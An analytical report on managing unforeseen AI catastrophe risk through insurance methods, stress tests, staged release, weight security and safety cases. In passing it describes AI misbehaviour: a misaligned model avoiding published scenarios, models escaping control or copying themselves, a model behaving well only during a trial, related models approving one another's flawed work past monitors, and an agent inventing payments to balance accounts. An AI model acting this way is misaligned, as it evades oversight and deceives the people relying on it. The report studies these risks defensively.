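The formula gives the other analyst's error relative to the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. Speculation therefore improves the estimate only if the underwriters are reasonably good at their job. Suppose they are too pessimistic, and the event happens once in a thousand years. The true expected loss is then $0.05 billion a year. The underwriters' estimate of $0.5 billion is ten times the true figure, while the other analyst's estimate of $0.1 billion is twice it.

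It is hard to know whether loss estimates for imagined events are accurate. Carpenter and colleagues accept that there is "no reality check" and add a random error to each estimated loss. They assume that these errors average out to zero, so the mean stays correct and only the uncertainty grows. This is generous, since people with the same training and data tend to make the same mistakes. For example, nearly every American insurer underestimated the risk of terrorism before 2001.

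Events that nobody has imagined are a larger problem. Carpenter and colleagues leave them out of the comparison because neither analyst can foresee them. This makes sense when deciding whether to pay for scenarios, but it doesn't help a developer that needs to know the total risk. If ten scenarios add up to $5 billion a year, the events nobody imagined could add $1 billion or $100 billion. The overlap between two teams' scenarios would give a rough estimate of how many both had missed, but the method has the same weakness here as it does for failures in AI models.

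Detailed stories can also distort judgement. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked other forecasters about a suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. Two events together can't be more likely than either one, but the forecasters gave the combination an average probability of 0.47% and the suspension alone 0.14%, because the added detail gave them a reason to believe the story.

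Carpenter and colleagues want their stories to be rich in detail, but that detail could inflate the underwriters' estimates of *λ*. They note that an inflated estimate could lead a regulator to ban or delay AI without good reason, and they propose keeping the writers and the underwriters apart so that the underwriters can treat a frightening story sceptically. That should help when writers become attached to their own ideas, but the underwriters still have to read the story. The agency could test whether the detail affects them by giving half of them the full story and the other half a two-sentence summary, then comparing their estimates.

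The scenario is also too detailed for its exact frequency to be useful, because a bomb of the specified size will almost certainly never explode on the specified corner in Atlanta. The underwriters therefore have to estimate the frequency of a wider class of events, and their answer will depend on whether that class is radioactive bombs in Atlanta or large terrorist attacks anywhere in the country. The agency should define the class before asking for an estimate.

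The opposite danger is that a company that has written fifty scenarios may start to believe it has covered everything. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people who speculate may underestimate how much remains unimagined, whereas someone who has never tried might assume that a great deal does. They also accept that writers may favour dramatic events or ones that resemble past scenarios. They suggest using varied teams and auditing how those teams choose their subjects, and argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios.

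Carpenter and colleagues' model also assumes that catastrophes occur at random. But a misaligned AI system might choose a course of action because nobody had prepared for it. If it had read the published scenarios, it would know which ones to avoid. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would make it harder for organisations to learn from one another. They think the best way to find out whether dark speculation is worthwhile is to try it. That seems fair, since the Treasury already runs a similar exercise cheaply.

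### War games and a data call for AI

Researchers already run exercises about AI disasters. In a 2024 study by RAND, an American research institute, teams played terrorists planning a biological attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts judged how workable the plans were, and RAND found no significant difference between the groups. The result applied to 2023 models, and current ones are far more capable. The exercise also started from a listed threat, so it could show whether AI made that threat worse but was unlikely to reveal a new one.

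Other exercises give the players more freedom. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, participants act as governments and companies and choose what to develop and whether to cooperate. People who ran 43 of these games over four years repeatedly saw races between players make the situation less stable (Gruetzemacher et al., 2025). A game like this can produce a chain of decisions that none of its designers wrote down. But the designers choose the rules, so a pattern that appears in many games may come from the rules rather than from how governments behave.

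RAND has also run war games about loss of control, in which an AI model escapes human direction. According to an August 2026 essay by Carpenter and colleagues, one conclusion was that governments and others had no common framework for analysing or responding to such an event. As with DyGIST, the most widely useful finding was about the response, because officials without an agreed way to share information or decide who is in charge would have trouble with many AI emergencies, whatever their cause.

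The essay points out that AI war games don't produce systematic estimates of what a disaster would cost. It proposes that the American government run a data call for AI, modelled on the Treasury's. Each year, officials would write a detailed scenario of an AI catastrophe, and insurers would estimate the losses. The existing terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

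Carpenter and colleagues argue that many effects of an AI catastrophe would be familiar, although it could be much larger than a terrorist attack, spread across the world and set off further disasters. This is their best argument, and it is especially relevant to unlisted threats. An insurer can estimate the cost of a week without cloud computing without knowing whether terrorists, a software bug or an AI model caused it. Many causes, including some nobody has imagined, would lead to a power cut, an epidemic or a failure of the payment system. Scenarios could therefore start from a short list of such outcomes without specifying a cause. This would not work for a permanent loss of human control, for which an insurer's records offer almost no guidance.

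Carpenter and colleagues also argue that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001, and that the terrorism insurance market is now thriving. This is weaker evidence for a data call than it looks, because the government agreed to share the losses in 2002 and the data call didn't begin until 2016. The government's money probably explains much more of the recovery than the data call does.

They also argue that the discipline of underwriting would calm exaggerated fears about AI. That would require insurers to estimate how likely each scenario is, which the Treasury doesn't ask them to do. A $240 billion loss with no probability is more likely to alarm people than to reassure them. An AI data call should therefore also ask for a range of probabilities, even a very wide one.

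Insurers know what they cover, but they know much less about how an AI model might fail. Officials could send developers the same scenario and ask them different questions. They could ask how soon developers would notice the failure, which records they would need and whether they keep them, whether they could withdraw the model, and what would happen to customers who depend on it. If several developers gave the same weak answer, officials would have found an industry-wide problem without identifying a new threat.

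Financial regulators are moving toward AI stress tests, though mainly to protect banks and insurers. In October 2026 the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). Australia's regulator plans its first AI stress test for 2027, and life insurers will take part (Recamara, *APRA stress tests expand to operational and cyber risk*, 2026). These tests may show how much damage an AI failure could do to finance, but they will not examine AI developers' safeguards.

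### Working back from failure

Unlike the designs described so far, which begin with an event, a reverse stress test begins with the result. Suppose the fire insurer from the earlier example, which collects $2.6 million in premiums, also has $6 million in capital. Ignoring expenses, it runs out of money if 43 of its $200,000 houses burn down in a year, instead of the expected ten.

If fires strike independently, an insurer will practically never face enough of them to fail. To find a realistic way to fail, it has to look for something that could destroy many houses at once, such as a wildfire or a fault in a popular make of boiler. It might also fail after far fewer fires if a court made it pay for something it thought it had excluded. An ordinary stress test with twenty or thirty separate fires would have missed these possibilities.

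The Bank of England states that the PRA expects insurers to include reverse stress tests in their own risk assessments. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *RBNZ Reverse Stress Test demonstrates resilience of insurers and improves risk management* (2026) reports on an industry-wide test, which found that life and health insurers would breach their capital requirements only after a combination of severe shocks. That is reassuring if the shocks are unrelated, but the combination may be much more likely than it sounds if one event could cause several of them.

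A developer can apply the same method to its safety framework. It might start by supposing that, six months after release, its model has contributed to $200 billion of damage, every listed threat is still rated low, and staff can't stop the harm within a week. The scenario describes the outcome without naming a cause.

For the failure to happen, tests before release must have missed the problem, perhaps because they examined one copy of the model at a time or because customers later gave it new tools. Monitors must also have missed it, perhaps because each action looked normal or because they checked too little of the traffic. Staff must then have been unable to stop it, perhaps because too many customers depended on the model or because nobody had the authority to withdraw it.

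Suppose the developer believes that each of these three protections has a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is 0.1%. In a reverse stress test, the developer looks for something that could defeat them all at once. For example, if closely related AI models run the tests, monitor the traffic and sort the incident reports, they might all share a flaw. Even a 1% chance of a flaw that defeats all three protections would raise the chance of total failure from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

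The team can now look for a specific flaw that would have this effect. For example, the model may be too willing to approve work that reads like its own. In tests on a single copy, this would look like a harmless preference. After deployment, coding agents at thousands of companies would approve one another's mistakes, and the monitor would approve them too. The mistakes would spread through shared software until payment systems began to fail. The incident-sorting model would give the first complaints a low priority. By the time staff understood the problem, withdrawing the model would also disrupt the customers who relied on it.

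A framework that lists cyberattacks and sabotage could easily miss this flaw, because the scenario involves no hacking and the model has no secret goal. The team can test for the flaw directly by mixing faulty work from the model with equally faulty work from people and other models, then comparing how often the model approves each. The team would then have a mechanism and a measurement for a threat that the framework had not listed.

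Some precautions would be worthwhile even if that test found nothing. The developer could use a monitor from an unrelated model family, have people read a random sample of the incident reports the AI system ranked lowest, and practise withdrawing a model from a few willing customers. The practice withdrawal would probably be the most revealing, since it would show whether a week is a realistic target.

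A reverse stress test still depends on imagination, because somebody had to think of models approving their own work, but it narrows the search to threats that could cause the chosen failure. The results also depend on which failure the team chooses. A team that starts from $200 billion of sudden damage won't find a slow loss of skill among doctors, and managers may prefer a failure so extreme that every route to it looks absurd. The developer should therefore repeat the test with several different failures, and let people who didn't write its threat models choose at least some of them.

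## Limiting cover when a risk cannot be priced

A stress test may show an insurer that one event could ruin it. If the insurer can't estimate how likely that event is, it has no sound basis for a premium, but it can still limit what it would pay.

### How each limit changes the worst case

Suppose an insurer sells liability cover to a maker of household sprays from 2021 to 2030, in ten one-year policies with no upper limit on payouts. These are "occurrence" policies, so each one pays for injuries that happen during its year, even if the claim arrives decades later. Nobody knows that an ingredient in the spray damages the lungs. It injures 20 people a year, or 200 in total, and each claim costs $1 million. Five of each year's 20 claim three years after the injury, and the rest claim after 15 years.

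The insurer could have used several limits. A cap sets the most it will pay for one event or in one year. Claims-made cover pays only for claims reported during the policy period. A sunset clause keeps occurrence cover but bars claims that arrive more than a set time (here, five years) after the policy expires. Short renewals let the insurer withdraw once it sees trouble, and an exclusion removes a cause of loss from the cover.

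| Limit | Insurer pays | Left uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $0 |
| $5 million per event, if each injury is an event | $200 million | $0 |
| $5 million per event, if each year's injuries are one event | $50 million | $150 million |
| $10 million per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Sunset clause | $50 million | $150 million |
| Claims-made cover | $35 million | $165 million |
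| Occurrence cover, but the insurer leaves after the first claims in 2024 | $80 million | $120 million |
| Claims-made cover, and the insurer leaves after the first claims | $5 million | $195 million |
| Exclusion for injuries from chemicals | $0 | $200 million |

The cap per event is the least dependable limit, because its effect depends on how a court counts events, as it did after the attack on the World Trade Center. Leaving the market early works far better with claims-made cover than with occurrence cover. An insurer that stops selling occurrence policies still owes money for everyone the spray has already injured, which is how old asbestos policies did so much damage to insurers.

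Most of these limits work even if nobody suspected the ingredient. An insurer could exclude that specific ingredient only if someone had suspected it. The insurer could instead exclude all chemical injuries, but then a company that makes sprays would have little reason to buy the policy.

The limits move the cost of injuries to the manufacturer and, if it goes bankrupt, to the injured people or the state, but they don't prevent any injuries.

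### NotPetya and silent cyber

In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from an update to Ukrainian tax software into company networks around the world. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not restore the data. At Merck, an American drug company, it disabled about 40,000 computers and interrupted production. Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion and claimed on its property insurance.

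Merck had all-risks policies that covered the destruction of computer data and did not exclude cyberattacks. Insurers call it silent cover when a policy neither mentions nor excludes a risk, so the insurer carries the risk without having charged for it. Most of NotPetya's cost to insurers came from silent cover.

Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government, in peace or war. The American and British governments had blamed the Russian military for the attack, which supported the insurers' case. But under an all-risks policy the insurer has to show that an exclusion applies. In 2021 a New Jersey judge ruled for Merck, partly because insurers had known for years that states carried out cyberattacks and had not changed the wording. An appeal court agreed in 2023, holding that the exclusion required military action.

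The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, a day before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. No state supreme court has therefore decided the point, and courts elsewhere could interpret similar wording differently.

The PRA consulted on silent cyber cover in November 2016, seven months before NotPetya, and in July 2017 it told British insurers to measure and manage their exposure. After surveying insurers, it wrote to their chief executives in January 2019 to ask for dated plans to reduce the cover they had never meant to give. In July 2019, Lloyd's told its syndicates to state in every policy whether it covered or excluded cyber losses. The rule applied to the first kinds of policy from January 2020 and to the rest in stages.

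Buyers and insurers can now see more clearly who carries the risk. The rule also produced many new exclusions, so some customers lost cover they might have won in court. However, they could find this out before an attack and buy a separate cyber policy.

The argument about war now concerns those separate policies. Since March 2023, Lloyd's has required them to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Applying the exclusion means establishing that a state was responsible, and governments took about eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya. Insurers are also still poor at measuring the risk. Their estimates for the ransomware attack in DyGIST varied widely.

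### AI exclusions in late 2026

Insurers are now dealing with "silent AI" in much the same way. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains why it worries them. A badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line can pass a whole defective run before anyone notices, and the insurer then gets thousands of identical claims instead of one.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), the Verisk subsidiary that drafts many standard American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. A narrower form, CG 40 48, set out in ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. Both apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which ISO defines as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses.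 Big I, a trade body for insurance agents, reports in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* that Verisk based this definition on ones that governments and insurance regulators already used.

Suppose a company uses a chatbot to write the instructions for a ladder, the chatbot gets the weight limit wrong, and a customer falls. The customer's injury is still covered under CG 40 48, but under CG 40 47 the insurer could argue that it arose out of generative AI, even though the company's staff should have checked the instructions. W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has proposed a much broader exclusion for any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The company could then lose its cover just because the customer's lawyer alleged that AI was involved.

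Even a broad exclusion may not apply to every system the insurer meant to exclude. A court might decide that the vision system Lyons describes, which passes or rejects parts, does not create "content or responses". ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents. Insurers that exclude one technology at a time can miss new ones, just as developers who work from a list of threats can miss threats that nobody has added to it.

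More than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests, according to CSIS. These figures overstate how much cover insurers have withdrawn so far. AIG, for example, obtained the option to use exclusions but said it had no plans to do so. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August, and no state-approved product to replace the lost cover. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI a month later. Still, Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have gone from "discussing to implementing" exclusions.

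A customer can't count on a silent policy for cover either. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

### Specialist policies

Some insurers sell explicit cover for AI, with low limits and strict conditions. Armilla insures customers for up to $25 million against errors such as false answers from a chatbot. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million, but customers must meet its safety standard for AI agents and then pass outside tests every quarter. AXA XL's generative AI cover applies only to companies that develop or run their own models, so it excludes a business that only uses ChatGPT.

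Munich Re's product, on sale since 2018, is the most relevant to unlisted threats. The insurer and customer agree how accurate an AI system should be, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Payment depends on the outcome, whatever the cause, so if the agreed figure is 95% and accuracy falls to 90%, the customer doesn't have to show whether new data, a bad update or something nobody had thought of was to blame. But somebody still has to have thought of measuring that outcome, so a policy based on accuracy would not pay if an accurate system manipulated its users.

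### What developers disclose about their own cover

When Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, it warned investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Companies list almost every conceivable danger in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. But Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that reportedly arranged OpenAI's cover, has also said that insurers don't have enough capacity for companies that develop frontier models.

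Anthropic's insurance had already failed to cover all of its copyright settlement with authors. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company has also promised to reimburse some other parties' losses without limit.

For most other harms, developers limit what they owe their customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business at what the business paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS describes Anthropic's terms as comparable. A hospital that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $200,000 under such terms. If the hospital's own insurer has excluded AI, the hospital bears the other $4.8 million. A patient who never signed the contract might still sue the developer, but would have to prove that the developer was at fault.

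### Will insurers make AI safer?

Supporters of insurance hope that it will make AI safer as well as pay claims. Schneider and Szpruch, in *The New Frontier*, argue that insurers should charge less for well-governed and well-monitored AI systems, and charge prohibitive prices for opaque ones or refuse to cover them. Trout, who now works for AIUC, expects that how this market matures will profoundly affect AI safety. Some precedents support this hope. Fire underwriters founded the body that still drafts many American fire codes, and car insurers pay for crash tests that have changed how manufacturers design cars.

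Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers had mostly competed on price and breadth of cover instead of making customers improve their security. Insurers may even have helped finance the attackers by reimbursing ransoms. They recovered from their early losses, but according to Semafor they did so partly by raising premiums and narrowing cover, which protects an insurer even if its customers become no safer.

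The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that the alarm about exclusions was overdone, because existing policies were already paying some AI claims and a dedicated market would develop as it had for cyber. CSIS, by contrast, fears that businesses will avoid AI if they can't insure it, and wants independent bodies to check AI systems so that insurers can price the risk. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS report.

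The two sides are mostly right about different losses. Insurers will probably learn to price common mistakes, such as the wrong advice from a chatbot that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars. They learned which precautions worked against fires and car crashes because those were common too. An unlisted threat has no record of losses, so an insurer can't tell which precaution deserves a discount. It could still require general precautions, such as keeping monitoring records and practising how to withdraw a model.

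Low limits make the risk acceptable to the insurer, but they weaken even that incentive. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, and a new safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an average of $50 million of damage a year. But an insurer that has capped its payout at $50 million would save only $250,000 a year on average, so it has no reason to offer a bigger discount than that.

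### Compulsory cover and a state backstop

If the law required the developer in this example to carry $10 billion of cover, its insurer would save the full $50 million and could offer a discount large enough to matter. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must.

No insurer currently sells AI policies anywhere near that size. A government that required one would therefore either stop frontier development, lower the requirement to what the market offers, or provide much of the cover itself. People who want the first result could get it more directly through a law against frontier development. The insurance requirement would also have to limit exclusions, because a policy full of them would do little about unlisted threats.

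*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report by AIUC with insurers and AI researchers, proposes sharing the largest losses in layers, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Under the Act, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, and the nuclear industry collectively covers about another $13 billion. The report treats the government as the third layer. The Act caps what operators owe, so if losses exceeded the cap, victims would depend on Congress to approve more money.

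For AI, the report suggests a similar private layer and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Developers would then have a financial reason to care about one another's safety. The government could ask the companies it protects for something in return for its promise. It could also share summary results from its classified tests of dangerous abilities, which would help insurers set prices.

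The industry layer would be harder to build for AI. The nuclear pool spreads $13 billion over about a hundred reactors, or $130 million each, whereas a $20 billion pool shared by five AI developers would cost each of them $4 billion. They would have to raise that money just after a disaster that might have ruined the value of all five companies. Critics of state backstops also argue that cheap public protection encourages companies to take more risk, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes this criticism of the terrorism scheme. CSIS recommends preparing a backstop now but waiting for better data on losses before committing public money.

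Legislators would also have to define the event that triggers payment. CSIS wants them to specify a kind of model failure, a level of losses and an official who certifies the event, so that victims don't spend years in court as Merck did. But a precise description could leave out the failure that happens. Legislators could reduce this danger by defining the trigger mainly by its result, such as $20 billion of losses in which an AI model played a substantial part. Lawyers would still argue about "substantial", but they would be arguing about an event that had already happened, and nobody would need to have predicted it. Catastrophe bonds, which Carpenter and colleagues mention as another proposal, have the same problem, because someone must specify in advance which disaster would cause investors to lose their money.

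### What the public cannot decline

An insurer that doesn't understand a risk can protect its shareholders by refusing to cover it. People who live near a laboratory, use a hospital or depend on a payment system can't opt out of AI risks in this way. Excluding AI from insurance would reduce the chance of an AI disaster only if developers or their customers changed what they did. So far the leading developers have continued with much less cover than their potential losses, so a lack of insurance is more likely to stop a small business from using AI than to stop a frontier developer from training its next model.

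Investors can also decline a risk. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reports that the filing has over 90 pages of risk factors, including the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. It does mention harm to the public, but securities law requires such warnings to help people decide whether to buy shares, and people who decide against buying are still exposed to the disaster.

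For a developer, the nearest equivalent of declining a risk is to withhold a model or limit what it can do and who can use it. A developer could also adopt the Lloyd's rule on cyber by stating in its safety framework, for every serious threat that researchers have described, whether it tracks the threat, handles it another way or has left it out. Anthropic's policy in 2026 would then have had an explicit entry for cyberattacks, even if the entry only gave a reason for leaving them out. The rule would not cover threats that nobody has described, since Lloyd's could demand a statement about cyber only because cyber already had a name. For those threats, the framework would need a default, such as a commitment to pause a release when staff find a serious problem that fits none of its entries.

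## Safeguards that do not depend on naming the threat

A developer can limit the damage from a failure it did not predict by releasing a model to a few people first, keeping a way to withdraw it, protecting the files that make it run, and having staff ready to respond. These measures work against many kinds of failure, but each has gaps.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and lets in more people as its confidence grows. Most of the benefit comes from having fewer users while staff work out how to respond to a problem. Suppose a model fails in a new way once in 50,000 conversations, and each user has ten conversations a day. Staff need ten reports to see the pattern and then three days to fix the fault. With 10,000 users there are two failures a day, so staff see the pattern after five days and six more failures happen during the repair,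 for a total of 16. With ten million users there are 2,000 failures a day. The ten reports arrive within about seven minutes, but 6,000 more failures happen during the repair.

This assumes that users report every failure and that the small group resembles everyone else. Security experts who try a model for two weeks won't see how it affects a lonely person over several months, which is how long some of the delusions involving GPT-4o took to develop. A small trial also can't show what happens when millions of copies of a model interact, and a model that recognises the trial might behave well until it ends.

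*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) describes a recent staged release by Z.ai, a Chinese developer whose staff helped write the framework. Z.ai was worried about misuse of its GLM-5.3 model, so it first let vetted security partners test it in controlled settings. It then opened access more widely through its own servers, and published the weights last. Z.ai could have stopped at any point before that final step, but it can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

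A developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about public releases. A careful public release doesn't protect against a failure inside the company, so a developer should also introduce internal use in stages, perhaps starting with a team that can't change the training code or the monitoring systems.

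### Withdrawing a model

If a model runs on the developer's servers, staff can respond to a fault by sending customers' requests back to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. They can do this before they understand the fault. It works only if the older version is still running and doesn't have the same fault.

Withdrawing faulty software prevents new failures but does not repair the ones it has already caused. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

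Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found a similar difficulty in an invented case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. A company that makes robots to work alongside people uses an AI agent to write the robots' software. It claims it could take the agent out of service in time if the agent began to pursue its own aims. The researchers challenged this claim partly because staff need time to respond after they detect a problem, and partly because robots the company had already sold would contain some of the agent's code.

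A developer also has to be able to afford to withdraw a model. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause in training, and later removed that promise. A company that earns most of its revenue from one model has a strong reason to wait for more evidence before withdrawing it.

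### Protecting the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring, train away its refusals and pass it on. As with an openly released model, the developer can no longer stage access to it or withdraw it. Good security prevents the theft whatever the thief plans to do with the model.

One method is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy a one-terabyte model, which gives staff time to notice. The limit would also slow a model trying to copy itself elsewhere. It wouldn't stop an employee from removing a disk, and securing the weights doesn't prevent harm that the model causes through the ordinary service.

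### Incident response

In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a firm would lose about $150 million if its staff spent 15 minutes looking for someone authorized to stop the system.

An AI developer needs someone on duty who can restrict a model without waiting for a meeting, using steps the team has practised. The team also needs spare time to respond. These measures help with many unlisted threats, but only after somebody has noticed one. They do little against an attack that is over in minutes or a harm so gradual that nobody reports it.

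One company's plan may also conflict with another's. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that safety frameworks concentrate on prevention and neglect how developers, cloud companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together. Countries already have to notify the World Health Organization of certain disease outbreaks within a set time, and nuclear authorities share a scale for classifying accidents, so neither group has to agree on terms during an emergency.

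Mengesha proposes a registry where each organisation files what it would do in a given scenario, what would trigger the action and what resources it has committed. Somebody still has to write the scenarios, but the registry could reveal problems that would matter in many other emergencies too. For example, a cloud company might discover that three developers all expect to use the same spare servers in an emergency.

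### A failure found on the third day

Suppose a new AI agent for office work has a flaw that nobody thought to test for. When a company's accounts don't balance, the agent sometimes invents a small payment to make them agree. If the agent is open to anyone, a million businesses will use it within three days, and it will corrupt the accounts of one in 200 of them. An auditor notices the false payments on the third day.

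The table compares an open-weight release with a hosted release limited to 1% of those businesses. The middle column shows a hosted release without stages, to separate the effect of hosting from the effect of staging.

| | Open weights | Hosted, open to everyone | Hosted, first 1% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses using the model by day three | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Businesses with corrupted accounts by then | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50 |
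| What the developer can do | Publish a warning and a corrected version | Switch everyone to the old model | Switch everyone to the old model |
| Further businesses affected over 30 days | About 25,000, if half keep using the faulty version | Almost none | Almost none |
| Can the developer find the victims? | Only if they come forward | Yes, if it kept records | Yes, if it kept records |

Staging reduces the early damage by a factor of 100, and hosting prevents nearly all of the later damage. The flaw might take longer to discover with so few users. But even if nobody noticed it for 30 days, the staged release would corrupt the accounts of about 500 businesses, a tenth of the number that the other releases affect in three days.

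None of these releases lets the developer undo everything. Customers with backups can restore their accounts, but a business may already have paid the wrong tax or dismissed a bookkeeper for theft.

With open weights, other developers may also have built products on the faulty model, and Tse and colleagues note that nothing guarantees they will adopt a correction. But open weights also let outside researchers examine the model directly, so they may find the cause sooner. A developer could keep much of that benefit by hosting the model for a trial period and publishing the weights afterwards, as Z.ai did.

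Developers of open-weight models have few other general protections. Tse and colleagues report that one of the most durable safeguards is to remove dangerous material from the training data, because a user can't easily restore knowledge the model never had. But the developer has to know which material is dangerous, so this safeguard is little help against an unlisted threat.

### Reversing the burden of proof

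A framework based on a list of threats does not delay a release because of a threat that nobody has studied. Affirmative safety instead requires the developer to argue that the model is acceptably safe, and missing evidence counts against release.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) borrows from industries such as nuclear power, where designers must show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. For AI, the paper suggests that regulators choose categories of risk and set a limit for each. Its examples include 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, and the same limit for serious threats to national security that fit no other category. This catch-all category would force developers to address threats they can't name.

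Some of the evidence could come from the measures already described. Wasil and colleagues would count information security and the capacity to respond to emergencies, as well as evidence that the developer can predict how its model will behave in new situations. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that affirmative safety could encourage phased releases, which seems likely because each phase can provide evidence for the next.

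The main objection is that perhaps no developer could meet the standard. *Taking control* (2023) proposed banning AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer had affirmative evidence of safety, but conceded that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". If that is still true, a strict rule would halt frontier development. People who think the danger is great enough would welcome this, while others would object that the rule treats careful and careless developers alike. A milder rule could require a stronger argument for safety as more people get access to a model and it becomes harder to withdraw.

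### Does a safety case escape the list?

Developers usually make such an argument in a safety case, which supports a claim about a system's safety with smaller claims and evidence. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that controls would stop it, that it can be trusted not to, or that people can defer to the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers. An argument from inability depends heavily on a list of harms, because the developer has to say what the model can't do. An argument from control depends less on such a list. For example, cutting off an agent's access to the internet rules out every harm that requires it.

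Safety engineers call a reason to doubt part of a safety case a "defeater". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) distinguishes between gaps in knowledge that more data could fill, randomness that can't be removed, and "ontological" defeaters, which are risks nobody has identified. The people writing a safety case can use an ontological defeater to record that they may have missed something, even though they can't say what.

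In their robotics example, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also ask the decision-maker to keep a register of what they don't understand, say whether it matters, and note any unease they can't explain. Such a register would have put the testers' vague worry about GPT-4o in front of whoever approved the launch. The researchers have not yet tested the register with real decision-makers, so there is no evidence that it leads to better decisions.

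It is hard to be confident in a whole safety case. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. Even for this fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part to be 95% confident in the overall claim, assuming the parts were independent. With 95% confidence in each part, overall confidence would be about 70%.

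A developer's claim to have thought of every important threat is likely to be one of the weakest parts of its safety argument. Suppose the developer is 99% sure of the claim, and there is a 1% chance of catastrophe if the claim is wrong. Missed threats then contribute a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the limit that Wasil and colleagues suggest for their catch-all category.

Anthropic's March 2025 policy called for a compelling case that no threat model it had left out carried substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that the developer should instead make this case for all the omitted threats together. If there were 100 of them, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, every one might look negligible, but the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10%.

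A safety case can miss a threat because of an assumption it makes. In a published safety case, for example, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developer. The company assumed that to cause such harm, a model would need to be as good as the best humans at acting unnoticed and have a basic awareness of its own situation. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

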